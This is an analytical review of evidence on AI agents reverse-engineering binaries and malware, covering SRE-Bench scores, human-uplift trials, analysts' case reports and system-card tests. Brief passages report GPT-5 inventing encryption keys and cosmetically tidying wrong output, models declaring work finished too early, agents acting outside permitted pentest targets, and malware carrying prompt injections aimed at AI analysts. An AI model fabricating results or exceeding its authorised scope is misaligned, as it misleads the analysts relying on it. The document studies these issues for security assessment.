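Compiler optimization and static linking, which mixes a program's own code with library code, hardly affected the four strongest models. Columbia University's DAPLab, which hosts the project's page, takes this as a sign that agents match patterns rather than reason about what the code means. The weaker models scored lower without names, which supports that view for them. But the small effect of optimization isn't evidence for it, because a model that reads machine code fluently would also be unaffected. Astra needs neither names nor tidy code,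 so it can work without the clues that pattern matching would most obviously use.

An evaluator who leaves the names in will overestimate weak models much more than strong ones. Real software often comes without names, and malware authors have good reason to remove them.

The original programming language had a smaller effect. Most models did best on programs written in C, and Spence and colleagues suspect that this is partly because decompilers produce C-like output. Astra was an exception in the public setting, where it did best on Go and worst on C. But its public figures include no games, and the refusals changed the order of the languages as well as the overall score. In the unconstrained runs, which include games, Astra did best on C, at about 90%, and worst on Rust, at about 82%.

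### A tiny program, a modified gzip and the real thing

To justify the expense of writing large programs from scratch, the researchers gave Sol and the older GPT-5.5 three file packers, each compiled in eight ways and without protection. One was a new program of about 1,100 lines. Another was gzip, a widely used packer whose source code is public, with about 200 lines changed. The third was the full-size private program from SRE-Bench.

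| Program | Sol: solved, of 8 | GPT-5.5: solved, of 8 | Sol: average cost | Sol: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and private | 8 | 8 | $0.90 | 4.5 min |
| Modified gzip | 8 | 8 | $2.19 | 9.9 min |
| Large and private | 7 | 3 | $31.45 | 94.6 min |

A new program isn't necessarily hard. Both models got a perfect score on the small one, so that test could not have shown that one model was much better than the other. Other tests that use small, newly written programs to avoid contamination may have the same problem.

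The gzip result suggests that contamination can make reverse engineering far easier, even after someone has changed the code. A model that recognizes the general design can identify what most of the parts are for with little analysis and focus on the changes.

However, the experiment can't separate the effect of recognition on cost from the effect of complexity. The private packer combines six modified compression methods with error correction and other stages, whereas gzip is much simpler, so some of the difference in cost comes from complexity. A better comparison would pair the private program with a public one of similar size and design. The researchers could also have checked whether the agents' notes mentioned gzip.

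The company Vetto is less worried about using public code in tests. Its *ProgramBench Vetted* describes a test in which agents must rebuild open-source programs that they can run but not read. Vetto argues that a model that saw the source code in training may still be unable to reproduce it from a description of what the program does. That seems right for reproducing a whole program from memory, but reverse engineering requires much less recall. An agent that recognizes gzip can look up the details in the binary instead of remembering them.

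### Does skill with source code carry over?

Spence and colleagues conclude that models that do well at source-code security are not necessarily good at analyzing binaries. They cite Sol and Fable, which are strong at source-code security but fully solved only 31.5% and 26.9% of the graded binaries in the public setting.

Low scores on a hard test don't establish this. The researchers never gave the agents the source code of the same programs, which would have shown directly how much working from binaries lowers the scores. They also compared public results here with a reputation based largely on tests without safeguards.

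When both tests run without safeguards, the mismatch mostly disappears. On ExploitGym, where models turn known flaws into working attacks, OpenAI lists 42.4% for Astra, 30.3% for Sol and 30.4% for the Mythos version of Fable 5.1. Their unconstrained SRE-Bench scores are 88.0%, 55.8% and 53.9%. Astra leads on both tests, and the other two are nearly level. Three models are too few to prove a general rule, and source-code tests could still mislead evaluators about weaker models, which depend heavily on names. But these figures give no reason to expect a leading model that is strong on source code to be weak on binaries.

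### Picking the right answer out of four

Astra's 99.2% with four attempts assumes that somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. The full distribution shows how often that matters:

| Successful attempts, of 4 | Binaries |
|---|---|
| 4 | 191 |
| 3 | 33 |
| 2 | 23 |
| 1 | 13 |
| 0 | 2 |

Astra produced both correct and incorrect solutions for 69 binaries, and the private grader determined which were correct. A user could not reliably find a correct solution by looking for agreement among the four attempts, because at least half of them were wrong in 36 of the 69 cases. Spence and colleagues suggest making the agent choose one solution before grading, but they have not yet tested this.

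How easily a user could choose among the four versions depends on the task. Someone who writes a client for a network service can try them all on the real server and see how far each gets. A faulty decoder may produce files that won't open. Faults in a malware cleanup tool are harder to spot, since it may appear to work while leaving some of the malware behind or damaging a file that nobody opens for months.

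### Few designs, a closed grader and interested authors

The 262 binaries in SRE-Bench are closer to five large problems in many variants than to 262 separate problems. The 19 programs share no source code, but those within a field are versions of the same design in different languages. All four games, for example, behave identically. Mythos solved almost everything in two of the main fields and almost nothing in the other two, so its overall score depends heavily on which fields the researchers chose. The score would have been much lower with another game in place of the file packer.

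Malware scores also depend on strict grading. An agent gets a point only if its tool removes all traces of a malicious behaviour, stops it from coming back and leaves harmless data alone. Anthropic tested its models with and without one extra sentence explaining these requirements. The sentence raised Opus 5.5's overall score from 76.3% to 82.1%, and Mythos's by less than one point. If Opus 5.5's whole gain came from the malware binaries, its score on them rose by about 24 percentage points. The main comparison uses the clearer prompt for Anthropic's models, and Spence and colleagues don't report the same test for OpenAI's, so the gap between Opus 5.5 and Astra may not be exact.

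The test is harder than real work in some ways. For example, the agents get no feedback from the grader, while a real analyst can often try things out on the actual service or device. The test is also easier in some ways, because every agent knows that its tasks have a solution, and the programs are smaller than large commercial products, which can have millions of lines of code.

Keeping the programs private protects the benchmark from contamination, but outsiders have to trust the grading. Other researchers can submit a model for testing but can't inspect the programs or check a disputed result. The programs will also become harder to keep secret as they pass through the systems of companies whose future models will take the same test.

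Two of the researchers work at OpenAI, one at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind, although the published results include no Google model. OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in how their models compare. They seem unlikely to have shaped the tasks to suit their models, because the August version, as Vals AI cites it, did not yet list their employees as authors. Their involvement matters more for the unconstrained results, which came from inside the companies and can't be repeated by anyone else.

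But those results exist only because the companies took part. Otherwise, the best evidence about Fable's underlying model would still be its public score of 0.32 on protected programs.

### Scores for newer models

SRE-Bench results have gone out of date quickly. In DAPLab's early summary of five models, the best solved 31.5% of the graded binaries, and DAPLab described the benchmark as far from solved. Within weeks, Astra solved 88.0% in the unconstrained setting. Opus 5.5 then solved 82.1% with one attempt and 98.1% with four.

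The paper does not yet include GPT-6.2 Astra and Mythos 5.2, which the two companies released in November 2026. Any improvement would barely show in pass@4, because the Astra model already tested failed all four attempts on only two binaries. The success rate for single attempts has more room to rise, especially on the game written in Rust. Astra solved 93.8% of that game's versions at least once in four tries, but only 35.9% of its individual attempts succeeded.

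## Studies of people analysing binaries with a model's help

GPT-6 Astra scored 88% on SRE-Bench working alone. The uplift a model gives a user also depends on what that user could already do. An expert who solves 90% of a set of tasks with ordinary tools can gain at most 10 percentage points. A novice who solves 10% can gain up to 90, perhaps even from a weak model that supplies the one step the novice was missing.

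The solo score does set a rough lower limit. Someone who hands over the whole task and accepts the answer will succeed as often as the model does:

solo success rate − success rate without the model ≤ uplift ≤ 100% − success rate without the model

If a novice solves 10% of the tasks alone and a model solves 60% alone, the novice should gain between 50 and 90 percentage points from the model's help. If the model solves none, the gain could be anything from zero to 90 points. The gain may fall below these minimums if people use the model badly or lack the tools that evaluators gave it, so measuring uplift requires experiments with people.

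### A survey and an experiment with 48 analysts

Basque, Doria and colleagues presented the most detailed experiment on reverse engineering, *Decompiling the Synergy*, at the security conference NDSS in February 2026. They first surveyed 153 people who had used language models for reverse engineering. About 43% were students, and 41% had more than three years' experience. Two thirds found the models occasionally beneficial, a quarter highly advantageous, and 7% unhelpful. Respondents mostly asked the models for summaries of functions, and reported that they were less useful on large, obfuscated or very mathematical code.

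For the experiment, the researchers recruited 24 self-described experts and 24 novices from the respondents. The experts averaged six years of experience and the novices two. Each participant analyzed two programs in random order and had a model's help with one of them, chosen at random.

One program was a server with its own protocol and the other was an encrypted file manager. Each had 26 functions and under 500 lines of code. Participants had to explain in writing how an attacker could read a hidden flag. They worked in IDA Pro, a professional disassembler and decompiler, and couldn't run the programs. When they had help, they could click on a function to have a model summarize it, rename it or check it for vulnerabilities, or ask questions in a chat window.

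Participants could choose between OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much stronger models have appeared since, including all those tested on SRE-Bench.

The software logged clicks, new names, the time spent in each function, and 1,517 requests to models over 109 hours of work. Two researchers independently scored every explanation from 0 to 8 and agreed on 98% of the individual points.

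### Novices gained more than experts

Basque and colleagues measured performance mainly as an understanding rate:

understanding rate = points for the explanation / minutes spent

With a model, the novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute (a reported 98.55% increase before rounding, p = 0.03). The experts' slight increase was not statistically significant. Novices with a model did not differ significantly from experts with or without one.

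The paper concludes that the model brought novices up to the experts' level, but this is true at most on average. Nine of the ten participants with the lowest rates when using a model were novices, but so were five of the ten with the highest, so the model evidently helped some novices far more than others. With only 24 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a real difference between novices and experts.

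The measure depends on speed as well as understanding. Someone who earns 2 points in 10 minutes and stops scores 0.2 points per minute, twice the rate of someone who earns all 8 points in 80 minutes. The paper doesn't list the novices' points and times separately for work with and without a model, so with a model they may have understood more, worked faster or both. Novices averaged only 3.8 points on the server and 2.5 on the file manager, so complete solutions were probably rare among them. An attacker usually needs a complete solution, so the number of people who found one would have been more useful for assessing risk.

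### Known and custom algorithms

Both programs mixed well-known algorithms, such as Base64 decoding, with code that the researchers had designed themselves. The researchers checked how often models and people gave functions an accurate name:

| Who chose the name | Known algorithms (13 functions) | Other functions (37) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 85% | 57% |
| People | 66% | 65% |

The models were much better at naming known algorithms than others, while people did equally well on both. The known algorithms were therefore no easier in themselves, so familiarity probably explains much of the models' advantage. The paper reports a significant difference between models and people on known algorithms but gives p = 0.4, which may be a misprint for 0.04.

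The experts' working times show a similar split. With a model, they spent significantly less time on four functions, all common algorithms. They were about two and a half times as fast on these, though the paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. They spent at least three times as long with a model on two functions with custom algorithms, and returned to one of these up to 14 more times on average. The model may have confused them about the custom code, or they may have used the time saved on routine functions to study the custom code more closely. Either would explain why their overall rate barely changed.

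This is evidence that gains were larger where a model could recognize something, but the unfamiliar algorithms were presented in a familiar format. The decompiler turned everything into readable C-like code, and the researchers deliberately left out obfuscation. The closest thing to a custom bytecode was the server's set of commands, in which single bytes stood for operations on a small block of memory, much like the calculator's codes. Participants asked models 22 times about the function that handled these commands, and they asked about only one other function as often. The paper doesn't report whether the answers were right.

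### When the model was wrong

Overall, using a model didn't make errors more common. Participants misunderstood something about the program in 20 of the 96 explanations, ten written with a model and ten without. But in three cases, all with a model, they described a buffer overflow (a flaw that lets a program write past the end of a block of memory) that didn't exist. The model had suggested the overflow when they asked for vulnerabilities, and each of these participants spent more than three times the average time on the function in question.

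Participants who used the vulnerability search more tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.35). False alarms probably contributed, but people who were already struggling may also have been more likely to try it. The ten best performers made half as many requests per function as the ten worst, which could mean that making fewer requests helps or that good analysts need less help.

Nobody in this experiment could run the program to test a suspected flaw. False alarms would waste less time if the analyst or an agent could run such tests.

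### A small trial with malware students

*REx86* (Lea, Ghawaly and colleagues, 2025) tested models that run on a single consumer graphics card, so that analysts who can't send malware to an outside company could use them. Students in a university course had three hours to work out the purpose of a malicious program written for the study. The program planted evidence on the user's computer of a fictional crime, which was enthusiasm for squirrels.

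Without a model, 3 of 9 students solved the task. With Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which commented on the code and answered questions, 5 of 16 did. With REx86, a version of that model fine-tuned on assembly code, 8 of 15 did. The paper lists larger sizes for two of the groups, but the counts given here reproduce its percentages. None of the differences was statistically significant. The paper reports p = 0.916 for the comparison between REx86 and no model, but that is the value for the hypothesis that REx86 made students less likely to solve the task. The correct value, for the hypothesis that it helped, is about 0.30.

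Lea and colleagues also excluded 17 students who had done poorly in earlier assignments. If models help the least skilled most, as the NDSS experiment suggests, excluding them would have hidden some of the benefit.

### The same model alone and with a person

Two hacking studies from 2026 compared people using a model with the same model working alone. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied penetration testing, an authorized attack on a network to find its weaknesses. The researchers formed 20 pairs of people with similar experience and gave one person in each pair, chosen at random, the agent Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours. The researchers then let the agent attack an identical network by itself.

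| | People without a model | People with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Runs that reached the internal network | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Runs with actions outside the permitted targets | 2 | 15 | 1 |

In its one solo run, the agent scored higher than the average person using it but didn't get into the internal network. With a person directing it, the agent got in 13 times out of 20, and the uplift in reaching the network was 50 percentage points. One solo run is weak evidence, since a model that succeeds 20% of the time would usually fail a single run. Still, an evaluator who relied on that run would have missed the most serious result. The best individual score, 158, came from someone working without a model.

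The opposite happened in a university hacking competition described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026). Participants could use three Claude models through a chat assistant, and the researchers ran the same models in four agent harnesses. The best agent would have come second among the human teams, for under $100 and in about four of the 24 hours allowed. Many participants evidently got less out of the models than an agent did.

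Reverse engineering was the only category in which people had a higher solve rate than the agents. Across the 12 combinations of model and harness, agents succeeded in 6 of 36 cases, about 10 percentage points below the human rate. But the weakest model lowered this average, and the two best agents each solved two of the three challenges.

In one of the failures, the program required a graphical display, which the agent's environment lacked, and the agent used up its budget trying to run it. In a second attempt, a person told the agent to read the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked and suggested looking at more of the program. The agent then solved the challenge. A low score for an agent working alone may therefore reflect an obstacle that a user could remove in minutes.

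Tang and colleagues also found that people with little hacking knowledge but a lot of experience with AI often did well, whereas most people who lacked both solved no more than one challenge. In the NDSS experiment, experience with models made no measurable difference, perhaps because participants mostly used ready-made prompts.

### Speed, refusals and self-selected teams

The RAND trial by Aguirre and colleagues also points to larger gains for novices. Among those who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it. Neither result was statistically significant. Novices gained most on the first questions of an attack, which suggests that the models mainly helped them get started. The models refused requests from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants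 had to ask at least three more times, so the gains might have been larger without safeguards.

The uplift in that trial was close to zero on the harder attacks. The agent that Sperisen and colleagues later tested solved all of them, so by the formula above, a novice who could install and run it would have gained nearly 100 points. The NDSS study used older models than the RAND trial, so its finding that experts gained little may also be out of date.

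Competitions provide larger samples but weaker comparisons. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* (2026) compares 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams on the same 36 challenges in November 2025. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall and 1.69 times among the top 5% of teams. The report describes a ratio of 2.17 for reverse engineering as near-parity among elite teams, although it is higher than those teams' overall ratio of 1.69.

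These ratios fit the idea that AI helps weaker teams most, but teams chose whether to use it. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that 17 of the top 25 teams at another Hack The Box competition used AI agents. If strong teams are more likely to use AI, part of the lead held by AI-using teams comes from skill they already had. Hack The Box also sells training in working with AI, which gives it a commercial interest in the results.

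### No trial has varied the format

None of these studies gave people the same program in a familiar and an unfamiliar format, with and without a model, so the published trials can't show whether uplift shrinks or grows when the code is in a custom bytecode. Lea and colleagues came closest, by keeping the program the same and varying how much assembly code the model was trained on. The model trained on more assembly did better, but with about 15 students per group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

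Uplift could be larger or smaller on unfamiliar code. The NDSS results suggest that models are less accurate on code they don't recognize, and novices would struggle to notice the mistakes. But people also find unfamiliar formats harder, so they would succeed less often without a model and have more to gain from one. An expert who needs no help with ordinary C might benefit considerably from an agent that writes a disassembler for an unknown bytecode.

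For the strongest models, the score a model gets working alone already narrows the range of how much a novice could gain from it. A novice who could solve none of SRE-Bench's binaries alone would gain between 88 and 100 points from GPT-6 Astra without safeguards, provided they could run it as OpenAI did. A trial with people would add little to that estimate, but much more for a model that scores near zero on an unfamiliar format, because the novice could then gain anywhere from 0 to 100 points.

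## Reports from malware analysts

Malware is a natural test of how well models handle unfamiliar code. The people who write it deliberately hide its logic and keep changing it. Spence and colleagues note that analysts usually have only the compiled program. A new version can't be in the training data of a model trained before it existed, although public reports on earlier versions may be.

Malware is an imperfect test, though. Most of it runs on ordinary processors, so the code under the encryption is often normal machine code. A model that gets that far has found hidden code but hasn't necessarily learned a new format. The people who wrote SRE-Bench's programs also knew exactly what each one did, but analysts have no such answer key for real malware, so their reports are only as reliable as the way they checked their results.

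### XLoader with GPT-5

An early case is XLoader, a Windows program that steals information and can load other malware. Its developers regularly release new versions, which tend to break the scripts analysts wrote for earlier ones. Running XLoader in a sandbox, an isolated system for watching suspicious programs, doesn't help much. The malware checks for signs of monitoring, keeps much of its code encrypted until just before use, and hides its real servers among dozens of decoys. Defenders need the real servers' addresses to detect infections.

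*Beating XLoader at Speed* (Bukhteyev, 2025) describes how the security company Check Point used GPT-5 to analyze version 8.0 of the XLoader malware. Bukhteyev used two workflows. In one, the model had live control of a disassembler, a virtual machine and a debugger, which pauses a running program to inspect its memory. In the other, he uploaded the malware and everything the disassembler had extracted from it to ChatGPT, which searched the files and ran its own Python scripts on them. Colleagues could easily reuse the uploaded files, but only live control let the model read values that exist while the program runs. Bukhteyev did most of the work with the uploaded files and used live control for checks.

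| Stage | Time | What the analyst had to add |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacking the program | 39 min | changes to make the script work on other versions |
| Decrypting hidden functions | not measured | missing parts of keys, a hint about a second encryption method, a breakdown into small steps |
| Identifying calls to Windows | 55 min | ten rounds of testing and error reports |
| Decrypting text | 20 min | very little |
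| Recovering server addresses | 48 min | the location of two missing keys |

GPT-5's first analysis of the program took less than nine minutes. It identified the encryption algorithm and likened the sample to XLoader, a name that appeared in neither the prompt nor the files. This is impressive, but it suggests that the model drew on published descriptions of older versions. It might have done worse on a completely new malware family.

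GPT-5 also sometimes invented an encryption key when it couldn't find one. When a wrong key produced gibberish, the model re-encoded the output to make it look tidy. Bukhteyev then required it to support every number with a quotation from the files or mark the number as unproven, and he forbade cosmetic changes to output that failed a check. These rules made the model more reliable, but it still couldn't find keys whose parts were scattered across the program.

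Bukhteyev concludes that work that once took days now takes hours. The four timed stages took about two hours and 42 minutes in total, excluding the decryption of hidden functions, which he calls the most complex and time-consuming stage. Nobody analyzed the same version by hand for comparison, so "days" is an experienced analyst's estimate. The time saved was probably large, but we can't calculate it.

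### From assistant to investigator

Bukhteyev had to spell out every step for OpenAI's older o3. GPT-5 could work from broad questions but needed help with the hard parts. Models have since become far more independent, and the best evidence comes from the analysis of a piece of malware called fast16.

fast16 is a Windows toolkit from 2005 that sabotages engineering software that can model the behaviour of nuclear weapons. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, built a benchmark from its own investigation of fast16 in July 2026. Red Sky Alliance's *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* reprints the work. Part of fast16 resembles an unfamiliar format, with 101 rules for finding and changing code in other programs and an engine that carries them out. Analysts have to learn what the rules mean from the engine, much as they would with a custom bytecode.

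Earlier in the year, five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had failed to analyze fast16 by themselves. At best, they classified it as a rootkit, a program that conceals an intruder's presence. But SentinelLABS reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used as assistants, reduced three weeks of expert work to 8–10 hours that a less experienced analyst could manage. This comparison may overstate the models' contribution because the researchers already knew what fast16 did. Still, it is an example of models providing considerable uplift on a task they failed alone.

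The benchmark has eight stages. The agent must first decode the program, then work out which engineering software it targets, compare its findings with public reports and write its own report. Several new models fell short. GPT-5.5 sometimes worked for a day or two without passing the first stage. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 got further but tended to declare their work ready too early. GPT-5.6 Sol finished all three of its runs. SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026) later reported that two of six model families finished the benchmark.

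Sol also made serious mistakes but recovered from them. In one run, it found that some of the 101 rules matched two engineering programs that fast16 doesn't target, and suggested that fast16 might be a general compatibility tool rather than a weapon. It then checked whether the matches together made a meaningful change, found that they did only in the real target, and withdrew the idea. Quarkslab's agent, by contrast, had stuck to its early false explanations.

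People released the evidence in stages and reviewed the work at important points, so Sol's success wasn't fully autonomous. SentinelLABS had also published its findings on fast16 before the benchmark, so newer models may have seen them in training. The experiments used more than 23 billion tokens across all models, but about 94% of the input was repeated text, which providers usually charge less for.

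The tools have also become much easier to get. Bukhteyev built his set-up by hand, but InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) describes a free project that connects agents such as Claude Code and Codex to professional disassemblers. It has over 200,000 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of its popularity. Rogue Authority's *Built for an AI at the controls* (November 2026) credited Claude Opus 5.5 with both the analysis and the text of an entire malware report. That sample was much easier to analyse than XLoader because it ran in a visible window with a notice that it was remotely controlling the computer.

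### A tool meant to stop AI analysis

In late October 2026, the developer Timo Zhang released Blind LLM Agents, an open-source tool meant to stop language models from analyzing and copying commercial software. SentinelLABS soon found signs that malware authors were trying it. CBINEWS's *本用于对抗AI逆向工程的工具，正被拿来藏匿恶意代码* (2026) reports that 210 files on VirusTotal, a site that scans uploaded files with many antivirus programs, matched the researchers' detection rules for the tool between 31 October and 17 November.

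Only 32 of the 210 files got a malicious verdict from at least five antivirus programs, so many of the others may be harmless. Two of the files appeared to be test versions of a banking trojan, malware that poses as a legitimate program to steal from bank customers. They were probably variants of Kremlin, which steals banking sessions through a malicious browser extension, according to Elastic Security Labs' *The extension you never installed*. Both files posed as SentinelOne's own security software. The same user had uploaded them, and VirusTotal had no record of anyone downloading either from the internet. It seems that someone was experimenting with the tool rather than carrying out an attack.

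SentinelLABS briefed an agent on the tool's decoys and gave it one of the two files. The agent recovered the malware's core behaviour without running it. The tool also didn't hide the files from ordinary antivirus programs, 19 of which flagged each one. It may even make the files easier to find, because SentinelLABS says the tool's traps can double as detection signatures.

Malware authors try to mislead AI analysts in other ways too. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from Cisco's research group Talos, reports 84 such samples in four malware families from January 2025 to July 2026. The most effective attempts influenced the result in about 35% of test runs.

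### An unfinished report with the right answer

SentinelLABS tested how much the briefing mattered by comparing runs with and without it on two sample files published by the tool's developer. Each run had a cap of 4 million tokens or 80 model responses, whichever came first. Without the briefing, the agent hit the cap before finishing its report, but it had already reached the same core interpretation of the file.

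The agent would have failed an evaluation that required a finished report but passed one that required only an explanation of what the program does. The capped run therefore measured how quickly the agent worked, whereas an attacker could have let it continue. The cap of four million tokens was also small, less than half the smallest budget in AISI's comparison of simulated network attacks.

An agent that averages more than 50,000 tokens per response runs out of tokens before it runs out of responses. An agent that works in smaller steps runs out of responses first, perhaps with most of its tokens unused. Raising only one of the limits might therefore make no difference, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that higher limits don't help.

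The briefing also reduced the need for a larger budget. Someone has to write the briefing only once, and it can help with every file that uses the same tool. An unbriefed test measures how well a model handles a protection it hasn't seen before, but attackers and defenders can both learn from earlier encounters. This comparison covered only two files, too few to estimate how much time a briefing usually saves.

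### Rebuilding a Turla backdoor

Recovering a program's core behaviour is easier than rebuilding the program. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the security company Intezer used AI agents to reconstruct the source code of three programs: the messaging app Slack, Apple's file manager Finder, and a sample of TinyTurla-NG, a backdoor that Talos attributes to the hacking group Turla. Intezer considered the backdoor, which gives intruders continued access to a computer, the hardest of the three.

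To meet Intezer's criteria for success, the code had to be easy to maintain, resemble code written by people, compile using only what the agents had written, contain no bundled third-party libraries and behave exactly like the original. GPT-5.6 Sol led the work in Codex, with help from Kimi K3. The agents wrote about 3,100 lines of code for the backdoor. The compiled result had 1,072 functions, compared with 1,041 in the original, and was about 2% larger.

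BinDiff, a tool that compares the structure of compiled programs, matched 1,034 of the original functions and rated the two programs 92.8% similar. Intezer's researchers acknowledged that this describes only the program's structure. A copy of the shop function that added 6 for delivery instead of 5 would have the same structure as the original, but every bill would be wrong.

The similarity score may also overstate the agents' performance. They wrote only about three lines for every function in the program, so many functions were probably standard code added by the compiler. Those functions would match even if the agents had misunderstood the backdoor.

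Intezer checked the program's behaviour separately, using its software to translate the machine code of both programs into a more readable form and compare each rebuilt function with the original. This could catch an error like the wrong delivery charge, so it is better evidence than the similarity score. But it still only compares code. Sending both backdoors the same commands in an isolated system would be a stronger test of whether they behave alike.

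The rebuilt Slack worked well enough for the researchers to add AI text completion. Finder still had gaps, for example in handling files stored only online. Intezer didn't publish how long the work took or what it cost, so we can't compare either with manual analysis. Intezer recommends that software companies obfuscate their code if they want to make such reconstruction harder.

### Sorting files and checking claims

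Security companies receive too many suspicious files for people to study them all. In Complex Systems' *Machine learning meets malware, with Caleb Fenton*, Fenton explains that full reverse engineering used to be too slow and expensive, so the industry relied on indirect signs that a file was malicious. Agents could make full analysis much more common, but at $6.00 per file, the cost of running Opus 4.6 on Elastic's virtualised password checker, screening 10,000 files a day would cost $60,000 a day.

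Defenders therefore still need a cheap first pass to decide which files an agent should analyze. In *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips*, a checklist for analysts, Zeltser (2026) also suggests capping how long an agent can run, so that it doesn't repeat a failing approach for hours.

False alarms are another problem with analyzing files in bulk. Suppose 100 of 10,000 files are malicious, and an agent detects 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would correctly flag 90 files and wrongly flag 495, so only about 15% of its warnings would be right, and someone would have to check all 585. Agents did worse than this on a related task in early 2026, when Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) had them search compiled programs for backdoors. The best model, Opus 4.6, passed 49% of the tests.

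Zeltser lists mistakes that are easy to miss in a fluent report. An agent may write that a tool found nothing when the tool had crashed. It may mistake a tool's help text for something inside the malware. It may treat packing, which compresses or encrypts a program, as proof of bad intent, although harmless software uses it too. He recommends confirming every important claim with a second method and holds the analyst responsible for the conclusions even when the agent leads the work.

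Agents will probably save the most time on tasks like decryption, where success is obvious, and less on questions about what a program is for. When GPT-5 decrypted XLoader's server addresses correctly, for example, readable domain names appeared.

### One skill for defence and attack

An agent that can read malware can also read commercial software, and may help an attacker look for flaws in it. Attackers already use the same products as defenders. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) analyzed prompts that Talos had collected from the computers of attackers who were running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Even a purely defensive project can produce something dangerous. Intezer's rebuilt backdoor gives defenders readable source code to study, but anyone who obtained that code could modify and use it.

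Companies can't easily solve this by blocking certain requests, because an analyst and an attacker may ask the same question about a program. They have therefore started to restrict who can use their strongest models for security work. According to Red Sky Alliance, OpenAI gives approved users a version with looser safeguards, and at the time of the fast16 tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 was available only to approved partners with government clearance. Zeltser advises analysts to narrow blocked requests or apply to one of these access programmes.

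Safeguards can therefore leave ordinary defenders with a weaker tool than the underlying model, as may have happened with Fable on SRE-Bench. For someone assessing risk, a defender's report of successful malware analysis is evidence of a skill that attackers could also use, but it doesn't show that they can break into a system, which also requires finding and exploiting a usable flaw.

### Successes without a count of the failures

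These reports show that models can help with difficult, real malware, but not how often they do. If a company tries a model on 20 samples and it succeeds on four, the company may publish reports on only those four, and readers would have no way of knowing that the success rate was 20%.

The companies also have products to sell. Bukhteyev's report ends by recommending Check Point's security software, and SentinelOne used the fast16 benchmark to advertise a webinar. This affects which cases they choose to investigate and publish, but it doesn't mean the results are wrong, and both companies describe their models' mistakes in some detail. Commercial interests don't all favour AI, since Quarkslab sells software protection and has a reason to show that obfuscation still works.

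Failures are especially useful because they show where agents get stuck. Nishizaka and colleagues reviewed their agents' failed competition attempts and found four recurring problems: relying on patterns from training, trusting misleading observations, losing track of long material and sticking to a bad plan. A report on one successful analysis rarely has enough detail to show how common these problems are.

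These cases also don't show how much an unfamiliar format matters. Nobody gave GPT-5 a version of XLoader without its protections, and the fast16 tests didn't compare performance on its unusual rules with performance on the same logic in ordinary code. The model's contribution is also hard to separate from the analyst's. Bukhteyev knew where to look for the missing keys, and a novice with the same model might never have recovered the server addresses. A company could provide much better evidence by giving a model every sample it receives in a month and publishing all the results, including how much help the model needed.

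## Assessments made before models are released

Developers of the strongest models run a planned set of hacking tests before a release and usually publish the weak results along with the strong ones, whereas malware analysts mostly publish the cases that worked. The results appear in a system card, a long document on a model's abilities and risks, and help determine which safeguards the model gets. In nearly all the hacking tests in the assessments that OpenAI and Anthropic published in September 2026, the model had access to the software's source code.

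### The tests behind Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems by itself, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Neither condition specifies the form of the code, so a model that attacked only open-source software could meet the first without being able to read custom bytecode.

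Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI paused only some of its work on Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the safeguards for internal use, including encrypting stored copies of the model, monitoring all its tool use, and testing its behaviour before staff can use it widely.

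The card describes six automated hacking tests. The scores are from the system card and the launch announcement:

| Test | Task | Source code available? | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | turn 41 known flaws in V8 into attacks | yes | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, newer flaws | the same, with flaws disclosed from June to August 2026 | yes | 39.0% | 5.5% |
| ExploitGym | turn 869 known flaws into attacks | yes | 42.4% | 30.3% |
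| SEC-Bench Pro | find 183 flaws in two JavaScript engines | yes | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| Sandbox Bench | attack 22 programs similar to parts of OpenAI's own systems | yes | 45.5% | 4.5% |
| SRE-Bench | work out what compiled programs do | no | 88.0% | 55.9% |

SRE-Bench is the only automated test that withholds the source code, and apart from its six firmware binaries, it requires agents to understand programs, not break into them. The automated tests therefore provide very little evidence of how well Astra finds and exploits flaws in software when it doesn't have the source code.

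Sandbox Bench comes closest to testing attacks on unusual formats, because 14 of its 22 targets are parsers, which are programs that decode files. Astra broke into five of the parsers and Sol into none. But both models had the parsers' source code, which shows how the file formats work.

As an example of the contamination it suspected in ExploitBench, OpenAI reports that Astra couldn't build an attack from the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different V8 flaw and used that. The drop from 100% to 39.0% on newer flaws doesn't measure the effect of contamination, because the original test gives full marks for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds, while OpenAI describes the newer figure as a rate of successful code execution. The newer test is more useful for comparing models, because Astra had already reached the maximum score on the old one.

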